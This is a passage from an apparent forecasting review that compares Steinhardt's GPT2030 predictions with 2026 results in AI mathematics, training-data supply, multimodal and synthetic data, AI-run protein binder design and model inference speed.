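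How much this matters depends on what mathematicians want from a proof. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede distinguish logical proof, which a machine can check, from intelligible proof, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. In *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026), they argue that a problem is solved only when mathematicians have both. Mathematicians used to get both at once, because nobody could write a very long logical proof without first understanding why the theorem was true. On this view, OpenAI had answered the Navier–Stokes question but not yet solved it.

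Tao had raised a related worry in a series of posts five days before that announcement (Tao, 2026). He wrote that the Navier–Stokes problem has little direct practical importance, since engineers already simulate fluids well. It was valuable as a source of new methods, and a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil it for that purpose. The damage may not be permanent. By 20 November Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had used AI heavily to write a readable proof of a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) ranks the Euler proof as the best digested of three new results and the Riemann proof as the least digested.

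Credit has become a practical problem too. Several AI solutions in First Proof's June round borrowed wording and labels from an earlier paper by the problem's author without citing it, which referees would have treated as plagiarism in a human submission. Only 4 of GPT-6 Astra's 10 solutions in October had adequate citations. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the origin of the Navier–Stokes proof circulated among mathematicians before OpenAI announced it, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. In early December the Clay Institute had not decided who should get the million-dollar prize for the Riemann hypothesis. Its president said that the rules predate AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*.

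OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the 4,000 problems it tried. Among the Millennium problems, P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and half of the Yang–Mills problem were still open in late November, according to Yam News.

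## Training data beyond text

Steinhardt expected GPT2030 to learn from much more than text and code. He named molecular structures, network traffic, machine code, astronomical images, brain scans, genomes and engineers' computer-aided designs.

One of his reasons was that users would pay for a model that can explain a protein or a design in words and edit it on request, so developers would add any kind of data that matters to a major industry. The other was that developers were starting to run out of text and would look for other large sources to keep improving their models. The largest he knew of were astronomy, which would soon produce exabytes (billions of gigabytes) a day, and genomics, at about a tenth of an exabyte a day. A model trained on such data might understand stars and genes much better than people do and still fail at simple physical tasks.

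The scarcity argument works only if text runs short, the other sources contain enough for a model to learn, and what it learns from them improves the abilities that more text would have improved.

### The supply of text

Steinhardt took his date from *Will we run out of ML data?* by Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), who compared the growth of training datasets with the amount of text available. They expected developers to use up high-quality text, such as books and scientific papers, before 2026, most likely in 2024, and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Even so, they gave only about a 20% chance that a shortage of data would significantly slow the growth of AI models by 2040.

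Two years later, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) moved the median date to 2028, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2026 and 2032. Carefully filtered web pages had proved better for training than hand-picked collections, which made the stock of good text about five times larger. Models can also train on the same text several times without much loss, which multiplies the effective stock by another two to five. The new estimate of the usable stock was 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

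With the usual balance of 20 tokens per weight, the relation $C\approx6ND$ gives the number of tokens a training run needs:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{20}{6}\,C}$$

Training with Steinhardt's 10²⁸ FLOP would use about 180 trillion tokens, well within the stock of text. Training with Epoch's 10²⁹ FLOP would use 580 trillion, nearly twice the central estimate of that stock, so text scarcity is a bigger problem for Epoch's forecast than for GPT2030.

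Many developers don't keep this balance, though. They train a smaller model on more text because it costs less to run afterwards. Meta used ten times the balanced number of tokens per weight for the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. At that ratio, training with the same compute takes $\sqrt{10}$ times as much data, and Steinhardt's run would also need about 580 trillion tokens. Language model datasets have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year, according to Epoch AI, while balanced training would have required a factor of only 2 to 2.2 at the historical growth rate of compute.

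By these estimates, text had probably not run out by December 2026. A balanced run of Grok 4's size would use about 40 trillion tokens, and one with Meta's ratio about 130 trillion. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that frontier runs could use all public text before 2030. After that, developers could keep making gains for a while by training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate this is worth up to about a hundredfold increase in balanced compute before the gains level off.

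Steinhardt was right that text was getting scarce relative to demand, but the median forecast for when it would run out had moved about four years later. Developers therefore had less reason than he assumed to start training soon on telescope and genome data.

### Why bytes are a poor measure

The amount of data a telescope produces depends on where in the system it is measured. The Square Kilometre Array is a pair of radio telescopes under construction in Australia and South Africa. Miles Deegan, who leads work on its computing infrastructure, told DatacenterDynamics that the Australian telescope generates about two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of raw data a second. *Handling a deluge of big data*, published by SKAO, the observatory that runs the project, gives figures for the later stages. The table converts all the figures to the unit Steinhardt used.

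| Stage | Exabytes a day |
|---|---|
| Raw signals, Australian telescope only | 170 |
| Signals sent on for processing, both telescopes | 0.09 |
| Data kept in the archive, both telescopes | 0.002 |

Computers align and combine the signals from many antennas and keep only the result, so most of the raw data is gone before anyone could train a model on it.

Genomic data have a similar problem. Stephens, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Big Data*, projected that human genomes would need 2 to 40 exabytes of storage by 2025. Spread over a year, the upper figure matches Steinhardt's tenth of an exabyte a day. Much of this data is repetition. Sequencing machines make mistakes, so laboratories read each stretch of DNA about 30 times, and a genome of 3 billion bases (the letters of DNA) produces roughly 100 billion bases of data. People's genomes are also nearly identical, so Stephens and colleagues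 expected to save the most space by storing only the differences.

A model learns from patterns that it can't yet predict but could learn to, and a file's size in bytes doesn't measure how much of this material it contains. More copies of a pattern the model can already predict teach it nothing. Random noise stays unpredictable however many examples the model gets, and in the scaling law it only raises the irreducible loss $E$.

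The Arc Institute in California trained Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, on about 9 trillion bases. At four bases to a byte, that is just over 2 terabytes of data. Genomics would produce that much in two seconds at the rate Steinhardt cited.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated how much text the web's images and video are equivalent to. One earlier estimate implied that an image contains at least as much information as 3 text tokens, while image models often use hundreds of tokens per image. They took the geometric mean of these two figures, about 30, and assumed that each second of video is worth as much as one image. From YouTube's upload rate and its share of internet traffic, they estimated that the web holds 1,350 trillion tokens of video.

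The inputs they list actually multiply out to about 4,000 trillion tokens. This discrepancy matters much less than the number of tokens assumed per image, because the same calculation gives 400 trillion at 3 tokens per image and 40,000 trillion at 300. Taken at face value, astronomy and genomics data would come to about 10¹⁸ tokens a year, a thousand times the stock of text, images and video. Villalobos and colleagues did not count this data as a lasting source because so much of it is redundant or noisy.

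Epoch AI's estimates have varied for the same reason. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* suggested that images, video and audio might triple the data available, and the 2025 report raised this to tenfold or more. If datasets keep growing 2.7 times a year, a tripling would cover 1.1 years of growth and a tenfold increase would cover 2.3 years.

### Whether images help with language

Suppose a developer has used all the available text and adds a trillion tokens of images. The model will probably get better at describing photographs, but the images make up for the shortage of text only if the model also gets better at tasks like writing proofs.

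Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, measured such effects in 268 experiments with models of up to 8.3 billion weights. They replaced the amount of text in the scaling law with an effective amount:

$$D_{\text{eff}}=D\,e^{vh}$$

Here $h$ is the other modality's share of the training data, and $v$ measures how much that modality helps (if positive) or interferes (if negative). For the effect of images on text, the estimated $v$ was −0.56. If a developer adds 100 billion image tokens to a trillion text tokens, $h$ is one eleventh and the exponential is about 0.95, so the model learns language as if it had about 50 billion fewer text tokens. Audio had no reliable effect on text.

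Other researchers found that adding visual data to training did almost no harm to a model's performance on text. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion tokens of text and another on the same text plus an equal amount of other data. Adding video made the model slightly better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding captioned images made it slightly worse, which Tong and colleagues suspect was due more to the captions' unusual language than to the pictures. In *More Than Seeing* (2026), matched models trained with and without visual content had nearly the same average score on 15 text benchmarks, though images brought small gains in coding and common sense.

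Model design may explain the disagreement. Tong and colleagues gave text and images partly separate weights by default, while Khandelwal and colleagues had both compete for the same weights.

The benefit of text for visual learning is clearer. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on 50 billion tokens of visual data plus zero to 200 billion tokens of text. The models got steadily better at understanding images as the text increased, and text also improved their image generation. Varied training data helps with visual tasks too. Tong and colleagues found that 20 billion tokens of questions about images, plus 80 billion of video, captioned images or plain text, worked better than 100 billion tokens of the questions alone.

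The measured effect of images and video on language ranges from slightly harmful to slightly helpful. These experiments give little support to the idea that images and video can replace missing text, though developers had good commercial reasons to build models that can see and hear. The models tested were small by the standards of 2026, and larger models could give different results.

Repeating the data doesn't help much either. In experiments by Khandelwal and colleagues, a second pass over the same images was worth 63% of a pass over new ones, a third pass 23% and a fifth pass 3%.

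These experiments did not include telescope images or brain scans. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues wrote that astronomical and other scientific data had not yet proved useful for training language models.

### Checkable problems as a source of data

Developers also found they could keep using more compute by letting models produce much of their own training data. Steinhardt had also considered a scenario in which a model writes 32 solutions to each problem and learns from about five of them. Epoch AI considers such synthetic data one of the two main reasons a shortage of text need not stop training compute from growing before 2030.

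The method that spread in 2025 is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its version with the model R1 in January 2025. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing the final answer or running the code. A correct attempt gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training algorithm then compares each reward with the group's average $\bar r$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

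$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

The algorithm makes the tokens in attempt $i$ more likely in future if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

People therefore need to supply only the problems and a way to check the answers. Epoch AI cites an estimate that R1's reasoning training used tens of millions of tokens of human data, from which the model generated trillions, roughly 100,000 times as many. More compute allows more attempts, and as the model improves, it begins to solve problems it used to fail every time, so those problems also start to contribute to its training.

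Generated tokens are less useful for training than the same number of tokens from people. The checker adds at most one bit of information per attempt, regardless of length, by showing whether the attempt passed. If attempts average 10,000 tokens, a trillion tokens add at most 100 million bits, or about 12 megabytes. The rest of their content comes from what the model already knew. Epoch AI points out that important abilities may lie outside what a model can generate in this way, and *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, also argues that such training has limited potential. The open problems that AI solved in 2026 suggest that any such limit is not very restrictive in mathematics.

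Synthetic data are riskier when their correctness can't be checked. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day in early 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, so synthetic text is plentiful. But Villalobos and colleagues note that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models tend to produce increasingly uniform and unrealistic text. Mixing in human text reduces the problem. For tasks such as writing a good essay, developers can use another model as the judge, but that model's mistakes then affect the training.

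This helps explain why AI advanced so quickly in programming, hacking and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. It also changes which data are scarce. Epoch AI expected hard problems with easily checked solutions to become especially valuable. A few million tokens of such problems may be worth more to a developer than an exabyte of telescope data.

### Scientific data in general and specialist models

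Leading developers treat their mixtures of training data as trade secrets, as Khandelwal and colleagues complain. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a model like GPT-6 Astra learned from genomes or network traffic. Developers do disclose that their general models increasingly train on text, images and audio together. This part of Steinhardt's claim has come true, but it was also the safest part, because GPT-4 already accepted images in 2023.

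Some of the best-known models for scientific data are specialized, including Evo 2 and AlphaFold. In 2025 the research group Polymathic AI released AION-1, which was trained on images, spectra and other measurements of more than 200 million stars, galaxies and quasars. Intern-S1, a general model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory released the same year, is closer to Steinhardt's projection because it handles molecular formulas, protein sequences and seismic signals alongside text and ordinary images.

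A separate model has technical advantages. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a modality making up a tenth of a shared model's training data can effectively use 66% of the model's capacity if it is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio. Nobody knows the figure for DNA, but if it behaved like audio, a biologist would do better with a much smaller model trained only on DNA.

A general model can also use a specialist model as a tool. The user then gets the specialist's prediction and an explanation in plain words, which was Steinhardt's commercial reason for combining the data. This gives developers less need to train one model on every kind of data. Steinhardt expected models to use tools, but he didn't consider that tools might replace new modalities.

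People can write out machine code and network traffic as text, so a general model may have seen plenty of both on the web even if its developer never decided to add a modality. Whether this exposure contributed to the hacking results of 2026 is unknown.

Steinhardt also predicted surprises, and he was right that models would have a strange mix of strengths. In 2026 they solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath while failing most freelance projects. But the biggest surprises came in mathematics and hacking, where training on problems with checkable solutions is a more likely cause than training on unusual kinds of data.

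His boldest suggestion was that such a model might form concepts people don't have. Evo 2 is one place to look for them. Researchers who examined its internal workings found patterns that match known features of DNA, such as the boundaries between a gene's coding and non-coding parts. They recognised these patterns by comparing them with features biologists had already labelled, which would make concepts unknown to biologists the hardest to find.

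## Forecasts and results in protein engineering

Steinhardt put "potentially" before protein engineering because it was the only skill on his list that depended on training data like AlphaFold's. He considered AlphaFold already superhuman in the field, but gave no benchmark, date or probability for GPT2030.

AlphaFold was an imperfect precedent because it predicts the shape of a given protein. An engineer has the opposite problem of finding a protein that does a particular job.

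### Predicting a shape and designing a protein

A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. A structure predictor predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. Many proteins have essentially one correct shape, and biologists had measured enough structures for a model to learn from.

According to Epoch AI, AlphaFold comes close to laboratory accuracy for many well-studied proteins but is less accurate for flexible regions and groups of proteins. It has saved some researchers a lot of time. The malaria researcher Matthew Higgins had spent years trying to work out the details of one protein before AlphaFold's prediction supplied the missing part.

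A designer starts with the job and looks for a sequence. A chain of 80 amino acids can take 20⁸⁰ forms, or about 10¹⁰⁴, and nearly all of them are useless. The most common job is binding, which means sticking to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work this way. Shanehsazzadeh (2026), in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude*, describes a typical campaign:

1. The designer chooses a target and the patch of its surface that the new protein should grip.
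2. One model generates backbones, which are paths for the chain without the amino acids filled in.
3. Another model chooses amino acids that should fold into each backbone.
4. A structure predictor works out how each candidate would sit on the target. The designer discards those where the predictor has little confidence.
5. A laboratory makes the remaining proteins and measures whether they bind.

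The hit rate is the share of tested designs that bind. The usual measure of binding strength is the dissociation constant, $K_D$. If $c$ is the concentration of the target, the share of binders holding on to a target molecule is

$$\theta=\frac{c}{c+K_D}$$

so a smaller $K_D$ means tighter binding. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, a binder with a $K_D$ of 3.9 nanomolar is occupied 72% of the time, and one with a $K_D$ of 45 nanomolar only 18%. Tighter binding can allow a drug to work at a lower dose.

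Early campaigns tested 10,000 to 100,000 designs to find a few binders. Recent ones need to test only tens or hundreds, partly because structure predictors remove many bad candidates first. The predictors still make many mistakes. Shanehsazzadeh tested them on 3,532 earlier designs, of which 391 had bound. On a score that reaches 1 if every binder ranks above every failure, AlphaFold 3 got 0.55 and a combination of three newer open models got 0.66.

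### Epoch AI's extrapolations

Docking means predicting how a small molecule, such as a typical drug, sits on a protein. In 2025 Epoch AI expected models to solve public docking benchmarks such as PoseBusters within a few years, even without being told which pocket of the protein to look in. It also cautioned that models did barely better than chance at predicting which small molecules bind on a test designed to resemble real drug discovery.

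Epoch AI expected that predicting interactions between arbitrary proteins would take longer, and called its own curve for this highly uncertain. The main problem is false positives. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, which gives about 200 million possible protein pairs. A predictor that wrongly flagged 1% of them would report two million interactions that don't exist. Protein designers can use a much weaker predictor because they need only a few good candidates out of thousands.

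Better methods were still possible. In the 2024 round of CASP, a long-running prediction contest, most teams working on protein interactions started from AlphaFold 2. A group that had improved on AlphaFold 2 beat them all, according to Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category*.

Epoch AI extrapolated general language models' scores on benchmarks of open-ended questions about laboratory procedures. It expected models to solve these benchmarks by 2030, again with wide uncertainty.

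None of these benchmarks measures protein design. Epoch AI noted that Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo had designed binders without mass screening in a few demonstrations, but Epoch had no trend in design performance to extrapolate. As with research mathematics, its method gave no date for the ability Steinhardt had in mind.

### Results from specialist models

The largest experiment used Proteina-Complexa, an NVIDIA model that generates binders. Manifold Bio, NVIDIA's partner in the study, tested a million designs against 127 targets, or nearly 8,000 per target. It found specific binders for 68% of the targets and none for the other 40 or so.

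In May 2026, the research non-profit Biohub released a family of open protein models (Biohub, 2026). One of them, ESMFold2, produced strong binders against five targets in cancer and immunology, according to Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026).

The highest hit rates come from well-studied targets. *ProteoCraft* (2026) describes a design pipeline in which 29 of 35 small proteins (83%) bound PD-L1, a target of existing cancer drugs. The same pipeline also designed nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, against an immune receptor called IFNAR2, and 4 of 9 bound. The nine include only the designs that the laboratory could produce, and such a small sample is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 14% to 79%.

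A larger set of nanobodies and ring-shaped peptides (short protein chains) comes from the Chinese company MoleculeMind. QbitAI's *19 projects, 18 successes* (2026) reports, from the company's own figures, that its platform found binders in 18 of 19 projects and that 139 of 453 candidates (31%) bound. The median project tested only 21 candidates. Antibody researchers have traditionally immunised animals or searched huge libraries of molecules, so testing this few candidates saves a lot of laboratory work, even if the hit rate is hard to compare.

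Enzymes have a harder job than binders because they must speed up a chemical reaction as well as bind a molecule. Cradle's *'Align to Innovate' benchmark* reports that the company's automated system beat the winner in two of the four enzyme challenges in a tournament of more than 30 teams, and tied with the winner in the other two. Cradle sells this system and ran the test after the tournament. The challenges involved predicting enzymes' properties, which is easier than designing a new enzyme that works. Epoch AI considers it an open question whether other biological problems will ever have data as good as the data used for structure prediction.

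### Language models that run the tools

In August 2026 Anthropic published results from protein design campaigns that its language models had run almost entirely by themselves. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview received the names of the targets, a few basic facts about them and a protocol of about 16,000 words. The computing budget was $10,000 for a single target or $50,000 for 14 targets at once. The models chose where on each target the designs should bind, installed open-source design tools and returned 30 ranked designs per target within 24 or 48 hours. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without changes.

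One of the 16 targets clumped together during testing and gave no usable data. On the other 15, 354 of 1,320 designs bound (27%). The hit rate was 80% on TREM2, a receptor on immune cells. Claude found binders for every target except MBP, a bacterial protein, for which all 90 designs failed. This failure was hard to predict from the structure predictors' scores, which were almost as high for the MBP designs as for those on a target where 60% bound.

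Several earlier design efforts had found no binders for TNFα, an immune signal that some very successful drugs block. Opus 4.8 found twelve. None of the 60 designs from Mythos Preview, the more capable model overall, bound to it. This is weak evidence about which model is better at design, because eight of the twelve binders were variations on one backbone and each type of campaign ran only once.

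It's hard to divide the credit between Claude and its tools. People had written an expert's working knowledge into the protocol, and Claude's rankings predicted binding only about as well as the structure predictors' scores. On TREM2, 9 of 10 designs from another automated workflow had bound, and the top ten from each of Claude's three campaigns did about as well. Claude's clearest contribution was choosing, installing and running the tools, which normally takes a specialist days or weeks.

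*Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) tested another approach, in which a language-model agent wrote instructions for Prompteina, a model that turns text into protein structures. Nine of the 89 designs tested bound the target, GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease. An earlier campaign had tested 30 designs and found none that bound, which would happen only about 4% of the time if its true hit rate had also been 10%. This system is close to the mix of language and proteins that Steinhardt thought users would pay for, although it uses two models instead of one.

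### Compared with human designers

The useful comparison is between a model and specialists who have the same software. Nobody designs binders like these unaided, so a model would trivially qualify as "superhuman" if it were compared with a person who had only pen and paper.

Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) calls a hit rate of 10 to 15% typical. That figure is an average over a public database that mixes easy and hard targets and includes contest entries from non-experts. Six targets on which the testing company Adaptyv Bio had held open contests provide a better baseline, because the same laboratory measured both sets of designs. The table counts only comparable new designs from the contests.

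| Target | Claude | Contest entries |
|---|---|---|
| TREM2 | 72 of 90 (80%) | 36 of 94 (38%) |
| RBX1 | 28 of 90 (31%) | 9 of 245 (4%) |
| Latent GDF-8 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Nipah virus protein G | 19 of 90 (21%) | 69 of 666 (10%) |
| EGFR | 10 of 90 (11%) | 20 of 284 (7%) |
| 15-PGDH | 1 of 30 (3%) | 1 of 106 (1%) |

Adaptyv wrote that Claude's hit rates were higher than those in all of Adaptyv's contests, but the differences on EGFR and 15-PGDH could easily be due to chance, as Shanehsazzadeh acknowledges. The best evidence on binding strength is for RBX1, where Adaptyv remade the winning entry and tested it alongside Claude's designs. Claude's best design bound more tightly, with a $K_D$ of 3.9 nanomolar compared with 45 nanomolar for the winning entry.

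Claude had some advantages over the contestants. Its reading list included results from four of the contests. It did better on latent GDF-8 without that help, though the laboratory had no control samples for that target. Some contestants also had older tools. The EGFR contest took place in 2024, and its organisers tested 601 of the more than 1,800 designs submitted, according to *Crowdsourced Protein Design*.

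People and AI agents competed directly in the TREM2 contest. According to thenote.app's *Claude-Enabled Protein Binder Design Shows Progress, but TREM2 Results Need Context*, 25 of the 65 human designs bound, compared with 12 of the 35 designs from six AI agents. The gap of four percentage points is far too small to show whether the people or the agents were better. One of the agents was Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model than those in Anthropic's experiment.

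Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, reached a hit rate of nearly 50% across 12 targets. Mythos Preview had reached 35% across 15 targets when it worked on one target at a time. Excluding MBP and TNFα, the two targets where it found no hits, would raise its rate to 41%, so an easier set of targets could account for part of the improvement.

Anthropic says in its announcement that Claude can design binders as well as leading human experts, or better. Shanehsazzadeh is more careful and points out that nobody ran a matched campaign with human experts. The results support calling these models expert-level at designing binders, and the models are certainly faster than human experts, since one handled 14 targets in two days. The results don't yet show that the models' designs are better than those a good specialist would produce with the same tools and budget.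 Steinhardt's claim is about protein engineering in general, so it would also have to hold for tasks such as catalysis.

Anthropic keeps the most advanced of these abilities out of its generally available models because people could misuse them for dangerous biological research. It offers them to vetted scientists instead.

### Time in the laboratory and the clinic

According to Twist Bioscience's *Twist independently evaluated Claude's AI-designed protein binders*, the company tested 1,260 designs in just under three weeks. Claude had designed them in one or two days. Eliminating the design time would make a full round only about a tenth shorter. Steinhardt expected that waiting for physical experiments would slow GPT2030, and it already slows AI protein design.

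Laboratory testing is still necessary because each new round of designs should draw on the results of the last. Anthropic's campaigns had only one round. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes what feedback can add when designing aptamers, short strands of genetic material that bind to targets much as proteins do. AI agents designed three batches against the blood-clotting protein thrombin and received the results after each. The hit rate was 0 of 167 in the first batch, 26% in the second and 42% in the third. The first batch failed because of a flaw in how the strands were built, so the gain from zero overstates what the agents learned about binding, but the rise from 26% to 42% was still large.

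A protein that binds its target may still do nothing useful. In the Bits to Binders contest, teams from 42 countries designed 12,000 small proteins to help engineered immune cells recognise CD20, a protein on some cancer cells. The organisers tested whether the immune cells multiplied when exposed to the target. Kosonocky, Abel and colleagues report in *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* that 707 designs (6%) passed, with teams' hit rates ranging from 0.6% to 38.4%. Even for the designs that passed, Dozic and Lareau (2026), in *Crowdsourcing functional cell therapy binders from generative artificial intelligence*, consider the medical value of such small binders undetermined.

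Antibodies are a more established kind of drug, but they also have to be stable, easy to manufacture and effective in cells, as *From Single Cells to Silicon* explains. *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence in Antibody Design* reports that the evidence for AI-designed antibodies still comes mostly from laboratory tests outside the body.

Clinical trials and approval typically take another eight years, so Epoch AI expected the drugs approved in 2030 to be ones already in trials in 2025. About half of drugs fail at each of the three phases of trials, so roughly one in eight passes all three. A binder that Claude designed in August 2026 would be approved in about 2034 if it entered trials immediately and passed every phase.

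AI could save more time before clinical trials begin. One study that Epoch AI cites found a median of 28 years between the start of research on a new drug target and the first trial. Most of that time goes into understanding the disease and the target, so designing a binder faster shortens only a small part of it.

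## How fast a model works

Steinhardt's median forecast is that a model will work at 5 times human speed. This is the ratio of the model's writing speed to a person's thinking speed, which is harder to measure. Speed matters more for writing code and proofs than for designing proteins, which have to be tested in a laboratory.

### How fast people think

Steinhardt looked at five human rates. According to a 2009 review by Rayner and Clifton, people speak at about 160 words a minute, read at about 300, and can follow recordings sped up to about 400. The other two rates came from an experiment by Korba, which *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language* (Lœvenbruck, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2018) dates to 1990. Participants solved short verbal problems in their heads, reported the inner speech they had used, and then explained their strategies in full. For each minute of thinking, they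 reported about 380 words of inner speech, and their full explanations ran to about 4,200 words.

Steinhardt chose 380 words a minute because most of the rates lay between 300 and 400. His figure for reading was probably too high. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert (2024) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that people read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260.

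At its median speed GPT2030 would produce 1,900 words a minute. The table compares this with each human rate.

| Human activity | Words per minute | GPT2030's speed relative to it |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 12 times |
| Reading non-fiction (Brysbaert) | 238 | 8 times |
| Reading (Rayner and Clifton) | 300 | 6.3 times |
| Clipped inner speech (Korba) | 380 | 5 times |
| Listening to sped-up speech | 400 | 4.8 times |
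| The same thoughts in full sentences (Korba) | 4,200 | 0.45 times |

Nobody silently says 4,200 words in a minute. Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel (2016), in *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions*, had 20 adults make up whole sentences silently and aloud, and they were only slightly faster silently. People seem to think quickly by leaving words out. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, compare this condensed form to notes, where the thinker already knows the topic and a single word can mean a lot. "Interview" might stand for an appointment, the worry about it and the need to prepare.

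Language models usually write out their reasoning in more words than people use in thought. If a model needs a full sentence to express what a person thinks in one or two clipped words, then 4,200 is the fairer human rate, and GPT2030 would think at less than half the speed of a person. But Korba's participants may have added reasons to their explanations that they hadn't thought of while solving the problem, which would make 4,200 too high. Steinhardt knew that models were wordy and thought developers could train them to be more concise, though perhaps not as concise as human thought.

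A smaller uncertainty is how many words a token represents. At three quarters of a word per token, 380 words a minute is about 500 tokens, or 8.3 tokens a second. Steinhardt suspected that a token was worth only half to two thirds of a word. At half a word, the human rate would be 12.7 tokens a second, close to the 13 that the compute forecast for *AI 2027* uses, according to *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*. The comparisons below use Steinhardt's 8.3.

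### The 2023 measurements

Lev McKinney measured the models' speeds for Steinhardt in early April 2023. He asked each model to count from 1 to $n$, with $n$ going from 100 to 1,900 in steps of 100, and stopped it after $n$ tokens. Since a number often takes more than one token, the model never ran out of things to write. McKinney then fitted a straight line to the times:

$$t(n)=a+\frac{n}{v}$$

Here $a$ is the delay before the text starts and $v$ is the generation speed after that. Dividing tokens by total time would have included the delay in the speed calculation and made short answers look slower.

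GPT-4 produced 493 tokens a minute, almost exactly the human rate, and GPT-3.5 produced 1,641, 3.3 times that rate. McKinney also tested Pythia, a family of small open models, on a single NVIDIA A100 chip. The largest, with 12 billion weights, produced 1,801 tokens a minute, and the smallest, with 70 million, produced 31,809. Making a Pythia model $k$ times larger slowed it by a factor of roughly $k^{0.6}$.

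That relation suggests GPT2030 could easily be slower than GPT-4. With 500 times the training compute and the usual balance between size and data, it would have about 22 times as many weights, which would make it 6.5 times slower on the same hardware. Hardware and software would have to become about 30 times faster for it to reach 5 times human speed. This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion weights, but it shows why Steinhardt's range went down to half of human speed.

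Steinhardt also had reasons to expect large improvements. Developers hadn't yet adopted several known ways of speeding up models, and they had a commercial reason to produce answers faster than people can read them. In the week before he published, GPT-4's speed had risen to about 540 words a minute. He couldn't tell how far the slowdown from larger models would offset these gains, and chose 5 partly because he saw little use for more speed.

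Speeds can also fall after a model's release. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that one version of GPT-4 produced about 3,000 tokens a minute when it was new and later only about 1,200. The measured speed of a commercial model depends partly on how its owner is running it at the time.

### Trading copies for speed

The forecast of 5 times human speed assumes that the owner gets as much total output as possible from its chips. Steinhardt also calculated what happens if the owner accepts less. By giving up $k^3$ copies, the owner gets one copy that runs $k^2$ times faster, so throughput changes by

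$$\frac{1\times k^2}{k^3\times 1}=\frac{1}{k}$$

When $k=5$, the owner replaces 125 copies with one copy that is 25 times faster. The 125 copies each run at 5 times human speed, so together they do as much thinking as 625 people. The single copy runs at 125 times human speed, so it does as much as 125 people. Throughput falls fivefold, so each token costs five times as much, but the single copy gets through a year of human thinking in about three days.

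Steinhardt derived this rule in an earlier post, *How fast can we perform a forward pass?* To generate a token, a model performs a long series of matrix multiplications, usually about two per layer. It can't do them all at once, because each uses the result of the one before. But many chips can work on the same multiplication, each holding a different square block of the matrix.

Suppose a block has $m$ rows and $m$ columns, and the chip handles a batch of $b$ tokens at a time, each from a different conversation. The chip can do $C$ operations a second, move $M$ bytes a second to and from its memory, and exchange $B$ bytes a second with other chips. One step takes as long as the slowest of its jobs:

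$$t=\max\left(\frac{2m^2b}{C},\ \frac{2m^2+4mb}{M},\ \frac{4mb}{B}\right)$$

The first term is for arithmetic, the second for memory traffic and the third for communication. Memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so in Steinhardt's example an A100 that handled one token at a time would use only 0.5% of its computing power while it read the weights. A batch of 256 tokens would take barely longer than a single token, because the chip reads each weight once and uses it for every token in the batch. If the network is fast enough, the smallest block and batch that keep the chip fully busy are both $3C/M$, or about 470 for an A100.

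Dividing $m$ and $b$ by $k$ cuts the arithmetic by a factor of $k^3$, but cuts memory traffic and communication by only $k^2$. The chip therefore finishes each step $k^2$ times faster and spends most of that time waiting for data. The model also takes up $k^2$ times as many chips and serves $k$ times fewer conversations at once, so the same number of chips serves $k^3$ times fewer conversations.

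Memory bandwidth limits how fast a model can run while its chips stay busy. The limit is proportional to $M^3/C^2$, where $M$ is memory bandwidth and $C$ is arithmetic speed, so it can fall when a chip's arithmetic improves faster than its memory. In Steinhardt's figures, NVIDIA's H100 does arithmetic about six times faster than the A100 but reads memory 1.5 times faster, which lowers the limit twelvefold. A slow network has a similar effect because it forces the owner to use larger blocks.

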